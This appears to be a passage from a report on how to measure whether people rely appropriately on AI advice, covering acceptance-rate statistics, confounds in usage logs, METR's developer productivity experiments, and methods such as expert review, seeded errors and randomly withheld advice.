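Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a quality score, Q, which runs from 0 at the bottom of the accuracy range to 1 at the top. They suggest using it to compare studies, but the score for people who accept advice at random varies with how often they accept. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, random users score 0.5 if they accept half the advice and 0.12 if they accept 88%. A low Q may therefore reflect a high acceptance rate. Discrimination is safer for comparisons because it is zero for random users at any acceptance rate.

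The method is harder to apply to tasks with more than two possible answers, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong one. A company that can't measure final accuracy can't use the method either, and the table suggests that borrowing a typical value of discrimination from research would be risky. Field evidence varies as well. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child maltreatment hotline whose staff saw a computed risk score for each case. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites the opposite result from Sele and Chugunova, whose human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

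### Plotting acceptance against reliability

Analysts can learn more from a log by splitting it by type of task, user or model version, and plotting each part's acceptance rate against its reliability. Suppose half of the 10,000 suggestions were for routine code, where 4,900 of 5,000 were right, and half were for difficult code, where 4,100 of 5,000 were right. If users accepted 4,400 of each, the plot is flat, and they accepted at least 300 wrong suggestions for difficult code, since only 4,100 were right. The overall acceptance rate of 88% doesn't show this. To find it, analysts need only the log and the reliability for each type.

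Now suppose that users accepted 4,700 of the routine suggestions and 4,100 of the difficult ones. The plot slopes upwards, as one would hope. If a1 and a0 are the same for both types of task, the first equation in this section can be rewritten as a straight line:

A = a0 + (a1 − a0)·p

The slope is the users' discrimination, and the height of the line at p = 0 is the wrong-acceptance rate. Here the slope is 0.75 (12 points of acceptance for 16 points of reliability), and the line implies that users accepted 95.5% of right suggestions and 20.5% of wrong ones. Voting researchers call this method ecological regression and credit it to Goodman (1953). It gives a precise answer, but *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) warns that such answers depend on strong assumptions.

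The assumption that a1 and a0 stay the same across tasks is doubtful for records of AI use, because people may learn which tasks the system is good at without being able to judge individual outputs. If users accepted a random 94% of routine suggestions and a random 82% of difficult ones, the plot would be the same, but they would have accepted about 832 of the 1,000 wrong suggestions rather than the 205 implied by the straight line.

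In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of participants responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, which psychologists call probability matching. Someone who responds at random to 75% of alarms when 75% are true, and to 50% when 50% are true, produces a perfect diagonal on the plot without being able to tell true alarms from false ones. Probability matching is usually a poor strategy. If one option is correct 70% of the time and the other is correct the remaining 30%, someone who always chooses the first will be right 70% of the time, while someone who chooses it 70% of the time will be right only 58% of the time. Researchers disagree about how common probability matching is, and *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* argues against treating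 it as people's normal behaviour.

If acceptance rises with the assistant's accuracy across types of task, this is evidence that users adjust to the type of task, provided that nothing else that affects acceptance, such as how serious an error would be, also differs between the tasks. Knowing that the assistant is weaker on difficult code, for example, is part of relying on it appropriately. The pattern does not show whether users catch errors within each type of task.

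### Changes after a release or a failure

A new model version offers a better test, because the same people do the same work before and after it. Suppose the maker of the assistant in the invented log quietly releases a version that is right 95% of the time instead of 90%. If users treat right and wrong suggestions as they did before, the three groups' acceptance rates will separate:

- Selective users go from 88% to 92.9%, because there are more right suggestions to accept.
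- Random users stay at 88%.
- Misled users fall slightly, to 87.3%.

The comparison works best in the first days after a release that users don't know about, before they form a new opinion of the system. It also requires a reliability figure for each version. Even then, a better model may make fewer obvious mistakes, so the errors that remain are harder to catch and a0 rises.

Trends over longer periods are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Its longest stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic argued that better models could not be the whole explanation, because the increase was smooth across model releases and improved capability alone would have caused a sharp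 jump after each one.

That argument assumes that people respond to a better model at once. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* describes a widely used account of learning in which a person's estimate of reliability moves part of the way towards each new result, so recent experience counts most. Suppose each result moves the estimate 5% of the way, and a release raises reliability from 80% to 95%. The user's estimate will average about 86% after ten outputs and 94% after fifty. With many people using the new version at different rates, a sudden improvement could easily produce a smooth rise in reliance. Anthropic's other explanations, including growing trust and more ambitious tasks, may well be right, but a smooth curve is not enough to distinguish them from slow learning.

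A drop in acceptance after a visible failure shows that users noticed it, but whether they were right to react depends on how much the failure revealed about the system. If a system has given 950 right answers in 1,000, one more error lowers its overall record by less than a tenth of a point. The learner just described would lower an estimate of 95% by almost five points. The larger drop makes sense if the error may be the first sign of a fault, but is excessive if the error was one of the expected 5%. People often overreact. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes research on "algorithm aversion", in which people discount an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it err, even when it still outperforms the human alternative.

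The bail study includes a clear example of overreaction. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the less skilled judges became much more likely to detain other defendants who looked low-risk. Angelova and colleagues detected no change in misconduct rates, so the extra caution doesn't seem to have made the judges' choices more accurate.

### Time, edits and reversals

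The time between an output's appearance and its acceptance limits how much the user can have checked, since nobody can read 40 lines of code in half a second. Suppose users accepted 3,000 of the 8,800 suggestions too quickly to have read them. If those suggestions were wrong as often as the rest, about 300 were errors, and a0 is at least 30%. That would rule out the selective users, who accepted no errors. The estimate would be too high if people accept quickly mainly when a suggestion is simple and likely to be right.

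Slow acceptance is weaker evidence of careful checking. Mishra and colleagues made participants view each car listing for at least 20 seconds, but the participants still accepted most of the wrong advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people took longest to respond when the explanation was extremely persuasive, but their accuracy did not differ from the other groups'. People may also spend the time on something other than the decision. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) found that people took longer to respond with an augmented-reality view than with a small map. When the researchers subtracted the time spent searching for the options, people working without AI took about as long to decide with either display.

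Later edits and reversals come closest to showing whether an output was right. Suppose users undid 400 of 8,800 acceptances within a week. If they undid them because the suggestions were wrong, they had initially accepted at least 400 of the 1,000 errors, so a0 was at least 40% before the reversals. But people also undo good work because their plans have changed, and many edits only rename a variable or adjust the style. An analyst who counts every edit as a correction will overestimate the number of errors.

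A log without reversals is just as ambiguous, because the selective users have no errors to undo and misled users may never notice theirs. To find errors that nobody noticed, someone has to review a sample of the accepted outputs.

Because people can reverse an acceptance, an analyst must also decide when to count it as reliance. Many programmers accept a suggestion to run it, then delete it if it fails. Their wrong-acceptance rate may be high at the moment they accept but close to zero by the time the code reaches customers. If accepting and testing is quicker than reading first, they are relying on the assistant appropriately. An analyst should therefore count the errors that remain at the point where they become hard to undo, such as when a programmer releases the code or a nurse gives the drug.

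## Other causes of high or low usage

People tend to use an AI more when they judge it to be more accurate, and *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes this as both rational and common. A log that shows heavy use where the AI is reliable and light use where it isn't may therefore mean that users know what it is good at, but other causes can produce the same pattern.

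### Usage that only seems to follow reliability

Suppose a company's AI assistant gets 95% of short tasks right and 60% of long ones, and employees think only of convenience when deciding what to give it. A short task takes one sentence to describe, while a long one takes half an hour to explain, so they hand over 80% of their short tasks and 20% of their long ones. Judging from the usage data, they would seem to be relying on the assistant sensibly.

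Then a new release raises reliability on long tasks to 90%. Before the release, a 35-point difference in reliability accompanied a 60-point difference in usage. If reliability had caused the difference in usage, employees should now hand over about 71% of their long tasks, but they still hand over 20%.

A manager could easily miss this. For example, there may be 500 tasks of each kind, of which employees hand over 500 in total both before and after the release. If the AI gets 440 of those right before the release and 470 after it, the success rate rises from 88% to 94%, although nobody has changed their mind about when to use the assistant.

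Flat usage has other possible explanations, though. If a mistake on a long task would waste a week's work, employees may be right to keep most long tasks for themselves even at 90% reliability. Or they may not have noticed the improvement. The learner in the previous section moves its estimate of reliability 5% of the way towards each new result. An employee who learns at that rate, has two long tasks a week and hands over one in five will see ten results in 25 weeks, and by then the estimate will have risen only from 60% to 72%. The company could test for slow learning by telling a randomly chosen half of its employees the new figure. It could test for convenience by making long tasks quicker to explain and seeing whether usage rises.

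*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Hua tracked 297 developers who had used the model in the three days between its release and the ban. In those three days, 82.3% of their pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) named Fable 5, compared with 26.9% in the two weeks after access returned. Part of that drop comes from how Hua chose the group, which included only people who had used the model in the first three days. Some may have been trying it because it was new, and others may have stayed with the model they switched to during the ban.

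With access to Fable 5, the share of pull requests merged within seven days was only 1.4 percentage points higher than during the ban (95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3), even though Fable 5 scored about 11 points higher than the usual replacement on a standard coding test. Hua suspects that developers mostly hand over work that the older model could already do. They also don't seem to have handed over harder work after other upgrades that year, judging by the length of their descriptions, the number of files mentioned and the share of new features. If Hua is right, the high merge rate partly reflects which tasks developers chose to give the AI.

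### Who uses the AI, and for what

People who give an AI only easy work will accept most of its output, while those who save it for their hardest problems will accept less. The strongest model may therefore look like the worst if it gets the hardest problems. Acceptance also depends on why people consult an AI. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that people often look for information that confirms what they already believe. Someone who asks an AI only for confirmation may accept nearly all the advice that agrees with them.

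The overall rate also changes when the mix of work does. If the invented company's 1,000 tasks become 700 short and 300 long, and employees keep the same habits, they will hand 620 tasks to AI instead of 500.

Usage can follow capability for similar reasons. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions. According to a summary by PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum, a language model rated how well research tasks suit AI, and the top fifth got two to four times as much use as their share of research time would imply. The bottom fifth, which includes most physical tasks, got almost none. Scientists may well have learned where Claude is reliable, but work that suits AI is also often already on a computer, which makes it easy to hand over.

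Comparing usage within the same kind of task removes some of these problems. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that scientists using ChatGPT followed up on its output after about a third of their requests, for instance to have it checked or revised. Within the same scientific task, they followed up more often when the request needed more expertise. Differences between tasks, such as writing and data analysis, cannot explain that result.

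Comparing each user with themselves also helps. When Hua pooled a week of pull requests from many developers, those that named the older model, Opus 4.8, had a merge rate 2.6 percentage points higher than those that named Fable 5. Within the same developer and project, the gap was 0.9 points and not statistically significant.

The group of users can also change, because dissatisfied people leave. Suppose 100 programmers see equal numbers of suggestions, and 60 of them accept 90% while the other 40 accept 40%, for an overall acceptance rate of 70%. If 20 of the less satisfied programmers stop using the assistant, the rate rises to 77.5%. If 20 newcomers who accept 90% replace them, it reaches 80%. The company now has a steady number of users and a rising acceptance rate, which GitHub interprets as growing trust, but no individual has come to trust the assistant more.

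### METR's developer experiments

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had the opposite problem when it set out to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. The people keenest on AI stayed away. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first experiment, in which 16 experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task, so they couldn't save AI for the tasks that suited it best, as they would in ordinary work. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

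METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they came to consider its results unreliable. The experiment had 57 developers, ten of them from the first experiment, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. As before, developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for that task.

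| Group | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taken at face value, the second experiment shows a modest speed-up, but both intervals include zero. According to METR (2026), the true speed-up is probably larger, because only the tasks that developers submitted could be randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of the participants surveyed, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

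Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would cut the total time by 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up from the experiment, it will show a cut of only about 8%, however carefully the researchers randomise the remaining six.

Lower pay could also explain the missing people and tasks in METR's second experiment. METR paid $150 an hour in the first experiment and $50 in the second, so developers had less reason to put up with working without AI. METR concluded from interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but that the lower pay probably contributed. Because pay and expectations both changed between the experiments, we cannot infer from the reluctance to take part how much demand for AI had grown.

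METR noticed further problems, which it judged less severe. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. The quality of the finished work sometimes differed too. METR said the selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. It thought AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of how much.

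When people respond to AI by taking on more of the work it suits, both usage and the apparent time saved can rise faster than the value of what they produce. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then doubles the speed of the pull requests, and the engineer keeps dividing the day equally. The original four documents and four pull requests would now take six hours, a productivity gain of 33%. But the engineer now produces four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. Under METR's simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between these two figures.

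METR has since tried giving every participant the same task, so that nobody can withhold one, though people can still decline to take part. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people are with AI than without it.

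### Demand is not appropriate reliance

The developers' behaviour is good evidence of demand for AI. Some of them turned down paid work on projects they could choose because they would have had to do half of it without AI. Surveys also provide evidence of demand, but it is weaker. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because an AI model estimated the salaries, the answers varied enormously, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded.

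Demand for AI, including continued use, is poor evidence that it makes people faster. In the first experiment, developers were slower with AI and still thought it had helped. Some said working with it took less effort, and many kept using Cursor, the AI code editor most of them had used in the experiment. Preferring easier work can be sensible even if it takes longer.

It is even weaker evidence of appropriate reliance, which depends on what people do with the output. In that same experiment, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to its code. They could want the tool and still reject most of its suggestions. Even a perfect measurement of speed would not show whether they rejected the right ones, because a developer can save time either by handing over the right tasks or by skipping checks that would have caught a serious error.

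### Defaults, targets and blame

Many people never change a default setting, so a feature that starts switched on will usually get more use than the same feature switched off. People also tend to accept more outputs when refusing takes effort. Suppose a wrong output wastes 20 minutes, and refusing any output means filling in a form for one minute. A user who sees a 4% chance of error expects to lose 0.8 minutes by accepting, which is less time than the form takes, so they accept. Without the form, the same doubt might lead them to refuse. The user's judgement is the same in both cases, so the difference in acceptance comes from the product's design.

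Designers can also make accepting advice take more effort. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites research on "cognitive forcing functions", features that make users think before they follow advice. These features reduce over-reliance, but users find them less convenient. If a company removes one to please its users, the acceptance rate may rise because people have stopped thinking about the advice.

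Employers can raise usage more directly, by setting targets for it. Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and tracked on internal leaderboards how many tokens (the small units of text in which AI use is measured) employees consumed, The Decoder reports. Some employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the rankings, according to Fortune (2026). In *The Pulse*, Gergely describes developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce who also deliberately used up tokens to meet usage targets. Meta's head of personnel had also told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, Fortune (2026) reports.

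Liability can raise or lower usage. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites research showing that delegation can shift accountability, and that people may be particularly reluctant to delegate decisions with serious moral consequences. A doctor has reason to follow a system's advice despite doubts if they expect to be blamed for departing from it, and to override advice that is probably right if they expect to be blamed for trusting a machine. Two hospitals with the same software and equally skilled doctors could therefore have very different override rates.

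### Habit and lack of time

Habituation means paying less and less attention to repeated prompts and responding by reflex. It pushes people towards whichever response is easiest, so it raises acceptance when someone spends hours approving a coding agent's actions and overrides when a doctor dismisses one alert after another.

People may delegate more to an AI over a session for reasons other than carelessness. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants completed seven tasks, each with a video, and chose how much to delegate to the AI. With each successive task, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by 22% (95% confidence interval from 2% to 45%). At that rate, the odds more than triple between the first task and the seventh. Participants' trust in the AI showed no such trend. They may have become careless,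 learned the task, grown comfortable with the AI or become tired, and the researchers could not tell which.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of this bias to people's preference for mental shortcuts. The report adds that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. People may therefore show the bias with one product but not with another.

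Sometimes people don't have time to check AI output. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees with that much output to read have to leave some of it unread, whatever they think of its quality.

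### What the log leaves out and what the screen leaves out

Users often know things that the log doesn't contain. In METR's first experiment, developers said that the AI failed to use important unwritten knowledge about their projects. If a team plans to delete part of a program next week, a programmer might reject a suggested change to it even though the change passes every test. An analyst reading the log would probably count the rejection as under-reliance.

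People also do work themselves for reasons unrelated to AI's reliability. Research cited in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* found that users who publish text ghostwritten by AI feel less ownership of it. Someone who writes their own letters for this reason isn't under-relying on AI, even if AI writes good letters.

Finally, usage rates may change because the maker changes which outputs users see. Suppose users accept half of an assistant's 7,000 high-confidence suggestions and a tenth of its 3,000 low-confidence ones, for an overall acceptance rate of 38%. If the maker hides the low-confidence suggestions, the rate rises to 50%, even though users treat the remaining suggestions as before and the number they accept falls from 3,800 to 3,500. Similarly, adding many minor alerts can raise a hospital's override rate even if staff treat the existing alerts as before.

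### Traces and checks

A single software release may change the model, the default settings, the speed and the rule for which outputs appear. To explain a jump in usage, an analyst should therefore first list everything that changed that day. The table shows the pattern each cause tends to produce in the log and how to test for it.

| Cause | Effect on usage | Trace in the log | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
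| Choice of tasks and users | Up if people hand over easy work, down if they save the AI for hard work | The overall rate moves, but rates within each type of task or user do not | Compare the same person on the same type of task |
| Defaults and effort of refusing | Towards the default or the easier response | A jump on the day the setting or form changes | Give randomly chosen users a different default |
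| Mandates and targets | Up | Use clusters just above the target, often on trivial tasks | Compare teams with and without the target |
| Liability | Up or down | Rates differ between workplaces that use the same system | Compare rates before and after a change in the rules on blame |
| Habituation | Towards the easiest response | Responses become faster and more uniform, even on difficult cases | Shuffle the order of cases and compare early ones with late ones |
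| Speed and convenience | Up when handing over is quick or checking is slow | Use falls when the system is slow, though its reliability is unchanged | Change the speed or the effort of handing over, and leave the model alone |
| Information missing from the log | Up or down | Overrides cluster around certain users or kinds of case | Ask a sample of users for their reasons soon after they decide |
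| Changes in which outputs appear | Up when the maker hides doubtful outputs | The number of outputs shown falls as the acceptance rate rises | Compare only outputs that users would have seen under both rules |
| Loss of dissatisfied users | Up | The average rises while each remaining user's rate stays flat | Follow everyone who started in the same month, including those who left |

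## Collecting the evidence that logs lack

After ruling out every other cause of high or low usage, an analyst still needs to know whether each output was right and what the user would have done without it. Most logs don't record either fact, but there are five main ways to find out.

| Method | What the company does | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Has experts judge a sample of accepted and overridden outputs | How often users accept right outputs and wrong ones |
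| Seeded errors | Places known wrong outputs among real ones and withdraws them before they do harm | How often users accept errors of the kind it planted |
| Randomly withheld advice | Shows the advice in some cases and hides it in others, by lot | How much the advice changes decisions and results |
| Shadow mode | Runs the system but hides all its output | How often the system is right, and how often people agree with it unaided |
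| Natural experiments | Studies a fault or an alert threshold that already exists | How people treat similar cases when the advice differs |

### Reviewing a sample

To review the invented log of 10,000 suggestions, the company draws one random sample from the 8,800 that users accepted and another from the 1,200 that they overrode, then shuffles the two together. The reviewers judge each suggestion without knowing what the user did with it, because they may look less closely if they know a colleague accepted it. They need to see the code as it stood when the suggestion appeared, and any evidence of whether the suggestion was right, such as test results.

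Suppose they review 600 suggestions from each pile. The piles differ greatly in size, so the company has to scale up each sample separately.

| | Reviewed | Found wrong | Size of pile | Estimated wrong | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 600 | 36 (6%) | 8,800 | 528 | 8,272 |
| Overridden | 600 | 236 (39.3%) | 1,200 | 472 | 728 |
| Total | 1,200 | 272 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

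The 6% makes the users look careful, but it is the share of accepted suggestions that were wrong. The wrong-acceptance rate, a0, is far higher:

a0 = 528 / 1,000 = 52.8%

a1 = 8,272 / 9,000 = 91.9%

Discrimination is 39.1 points, so these users can partly tell good suggestions from bad ones, but they still accept more than half of the bad ones. They also override 728 good suggestions, 61% of all their overrides.

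Whether they should have caught more errors depends on how long checking takes. In the earlier example, an uncaught error wasted 100 minutes and a check took half a minute. At 90% reliability, such a check is worthwhile if it catches at least one in 20 of the errors, so these users should probably be checking every suggestion. The review does not show whether they skip the check or do it and miss the error. Acceptance times may help to distinguish the two, which matters because people who skip checks may need quicker ones, while people who miss errors need better ones.

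### How many cases to review

The review measures a1 much more precisely than a0. The 95% confidence interval is 91.5% to 92.3% for a1 but about 45% to 61% for a0. Each error found among the reviewed accepted suggestions represents about 15 in the full log, so small chance differences in the count can change the estimate of a0 considerably. If reviewers had found 46 errors instead of 36, the estimate would have been 58.8%. The company could narrow the margin for a0 from about 8 points to about 7, at no extra cost, by reviewing 900 accepted suggestions and 300 overridden ones.

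As a rule of thumb, estimating a0 to within 10 points takes about 96 wrong cases, and to within 5 points about 384. These figures come from the usual formula for a percentage,

n = 1.96² · a0 · (1 − a0) / m²

where m is the margin of error and a0 is set at 50%, the value that requires the most cases. Only wrong cases count towards n. If a company samples the whole log at random, it has to review about 960 outputs to find 96 errors when the system is right 90% of the time, and about 96,000 when it is right 99.9% of the time. At ten minutes per review, that is 160 hours of work in one case and 16,000 in the other, or roughly nine years for one full-time reviewer.

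Companies with reliable systems therefore need to look where errors are likely. Suppose automated tests flag 1,000 of the 8,800 accepted suggestions as suspicious. Reviewers check 300 of the flagged suggestions and find 120 wrong, then check 300 of the other 7,800 and find five wrong. Scaling each result to the size of its group gives an estimated 400 + 130 = 530 wrong acceptances, with a margin of error of about 120, compared with about 160 for 600 random reviews. Pooling the two samples, with 125 errors in 600 reviews, would wrongly suggest that users had accepted about 1,800 wrong suggestions. A company that reviewed only flagged suggestions would miss the estimated 130 errors its tests did not detect, which may also be the hardest for users to spot.

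*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes something similar for companies whose AI systems help to develop new AI. The companies would take random samples of AI-generated work and record whether a person had reviewed each item, what defects it had and whether anyone found them before it went into use. The paper rates the feasibility of doing this as low to moderate. One difficulty is that people and AI often write different parts of the same item, so the company has to track who wrote what.

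### When reviewers are wrong

Reviewers' own mistakes can move the result as much as chance does. Suppose reviewers recognise every error but also wrongly mark 2% of the good suggestions as errors. Because most good suggestions were accepted, this adds about 165 false errors to the accepted suggestions and only 15 to the rest. The estimate of a0 then rises from 52.8% to 58.8%.

The bias can also go the other way. Users accept some errors because they look convincing, and those errors may convince the reviewers too. If reviewers miss half of the accepted errors but none of the overridden ones, a0 appears to be only 36%.

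Having several reviewers judge the same cases helps catch careless mistakes, but their agreement does not prove that they are right. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, warn that experts may agree because they share a false belief or a bias, and that the data alone cannot rule this out. Where possible, reviewers should test an output instead of just reading it, for example by running the code or looking up what happened to the patient.

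In some cases, nobody can find out the right answer. If doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient, nobody will learn whether the patient would have recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) examines predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest and finds that several ways of filling in the unknown answers are equally defensible. Models built on them perform about equally well on patients whose outcome is known, but can make drastically different predictions for patients whose outcome is unknown. Reviewers should therefore be free to answer "cannot tell", and the company can then calculate a0 twice. If reviewers gave that answer for 12 of the 600 accepted suggestions, a0 would be 52.8% counting all 12 as right and 59.9% counting all 12 as wrong.

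### Planting errors

A company that seeds errors knows the right answer in advance and doesn't have to search for mistakes. In the invented log, 96 seeded errors would give about the same precision as 960 random reviews. However, seeded errors can't be used to estimate a1, so the company can use them to detect whether users accept too much, but not whether users reject too much.

Airports use the method routinely. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many airports project stored images of weapons and other threats onto X-ray images of real luggage. The results measure how well security officers detect threats, and the officers get feedback they would otherwise almost never receive, because real bombs are rare.

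Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, suggest testing people who approve the actions of AI agents in banks. The bank would periodically insert an action that is clearly wrong but harmless, intercept it if the person approves it, and count how many such actions the person catches. An agent would count as supervised at every step only if approval logs showed people taking time, making edits and sometimes refusing. If people approved reflexively, the bank would have to classify the agent as more autonomous, regardless of its settings. The proposal comes from a working draft that reports no catch rates. The section on coding agents covers a seeded test of 1,053 people.

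The main assumption behind seeding errors is that they are as hard to catch as real ones. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes worked correctly, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. Participants who missed silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some saw the evidence and misread it. If a company planted only visible failures, the same people could score very well. Reusing real errors that reviewers found in earlier outputs is safer, but it leaves out the kinds of error that nobody has found yet.

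Seeds can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people looked at fewer objects in each image and detected a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained a target than when 50% did. Adding 96 seeds to a log that already contains 1,000 errors hardly changes how often users see an error. But if the system is right 99.9% of the time, a log of 10,000 outputs contains only ten real errors, and 96 seeds would make errors more than ten times as common. Users might become more alert, and the company would then overestimate how many errors they normally catch. Airports want that extra alertness, but a company that wants an accurate measurement has to plant errors sparingly. At one seed per 10,000 outputs, collecting 96 would take 960,000 outputs.

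### Withholding the advice

Expert review and seeded errors show whether users accept wrong outputs, but not whether the AI's advice influenced them. A company can find that out by generating the advice in all cases and showing it in only a random half of them.

Researchers have done this in American courts with the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that judges see when they decide whether to release someone after an arrest or require cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one in Utah with 9,855 cases. The table shows how often judges' decisions matched the recommendation that came with the score.

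| Trial | Agreement when judges did not see the recommendation | Agreement when they saw it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | 69.9% | 75.5% | 5.6 points |
| Utah | 42.3% | 48.3% | 6.0 points |

An ordinary log from Dane County would show an acceptance rate of 75.5%. Most of that agreement would have occurred without the advice, which on balance changed about one decision in 18. The standard error is 2 percentage points, so the true net change could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points. The judge's error rate did not improve with the advice. In Utah, judges imposed bail against a recommendation to release in 46% of all cases when they saw the recommendation and 53% when they did not.

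Randomising case by case assumes that seeing the advice in one case doesn't affect the next, which is doubtful because people learn from a tool, tire of it or come to depend on it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. In a case-by-case trial, the tool has already influenced people when they decide cases without advice, so those cases don't show what they would do if they had never had it.

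Wang and Baiocchi recommend assigning people, rather than cases, to several schedules. Some always see the advice, some never do, some start at staggered dates and some stop at staggered dates. Suppose that after six months doctors make the right diagnosis in the following shares of cases:

- 80% if they have never had the advice
- 85% if they see it today for the first time
- 80% if they have had it throughout
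- 76% if they had it until yesterday

A trial that compared only doctors who always had the advice with doctors who never had it would find no effect. The fuller design shows that the advice helps at first (+5 points), that long use cancels the gain (−5 points), and that doctors who lose the advice do worse than those who never had it (−4 points). The hospital would then have reason to keep the tool and work on how doctors use it. The fuller design needs more people, however, because it divides them among many schedules. The simpler trial can be more efficient for measuring only the overall effect.

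Withholding good advice is also an ethical problem. Shadow mode has the same problem, especially when the system detects a danger and no one is told. But companies often have to test a new system before launch anyway, and shadow mode then costs little and puts nobody at risk from bad advice. The section on clinical decision support includes an example from Nairobi.

Shadow mode would not have distinguished between the two doctors described earlier, whose acceptance rates were both 87%. The company would learn only that the advice changed 70 of each doctor's 1,000 decisions. To find out that one doctor mostly switched to right answers and the other mostly to wrong ones, it would also need to know which recommendations were right. The way doctors decide without advice may also change between the shadow period and the launch, for example because the hospital gets busier. Randomly withholding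 advice avoids this problem, because the cases with and without advice come from the same weeks.

### Faults and alert thresholds

Sometimes a product has already shown different advice for similar cases, and an analyst can compare them afterwards. For example, if a hospital's system raises an alert when a patient's risk reaches 20%, patients at 19.9% and 20.1% are almost equally ill, but doctors see an alert only for the second group. If treatment rates jump at 20%, the alert probably caused the jump. This comparison takes little work, but it shows the alert's effect only for patients near the threshold. It also fails if patients just above and just below the threshold differ in other ways, which can happen when a score moves in steps. One extra point may then mean an additional hospital stay that doctors would have noticed without any alert.

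Faults are rarer but more useful, because they show how people respond to errors that nobody could ethically plant. Researchers were able to study one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers at the county's hotline for child abuse and neglect decide which reports a social worker should investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from records such as the family's earlier contact with welfare services and the criminal courts. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home scored 18 or more, the screen also showed a "mandatory" flag, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

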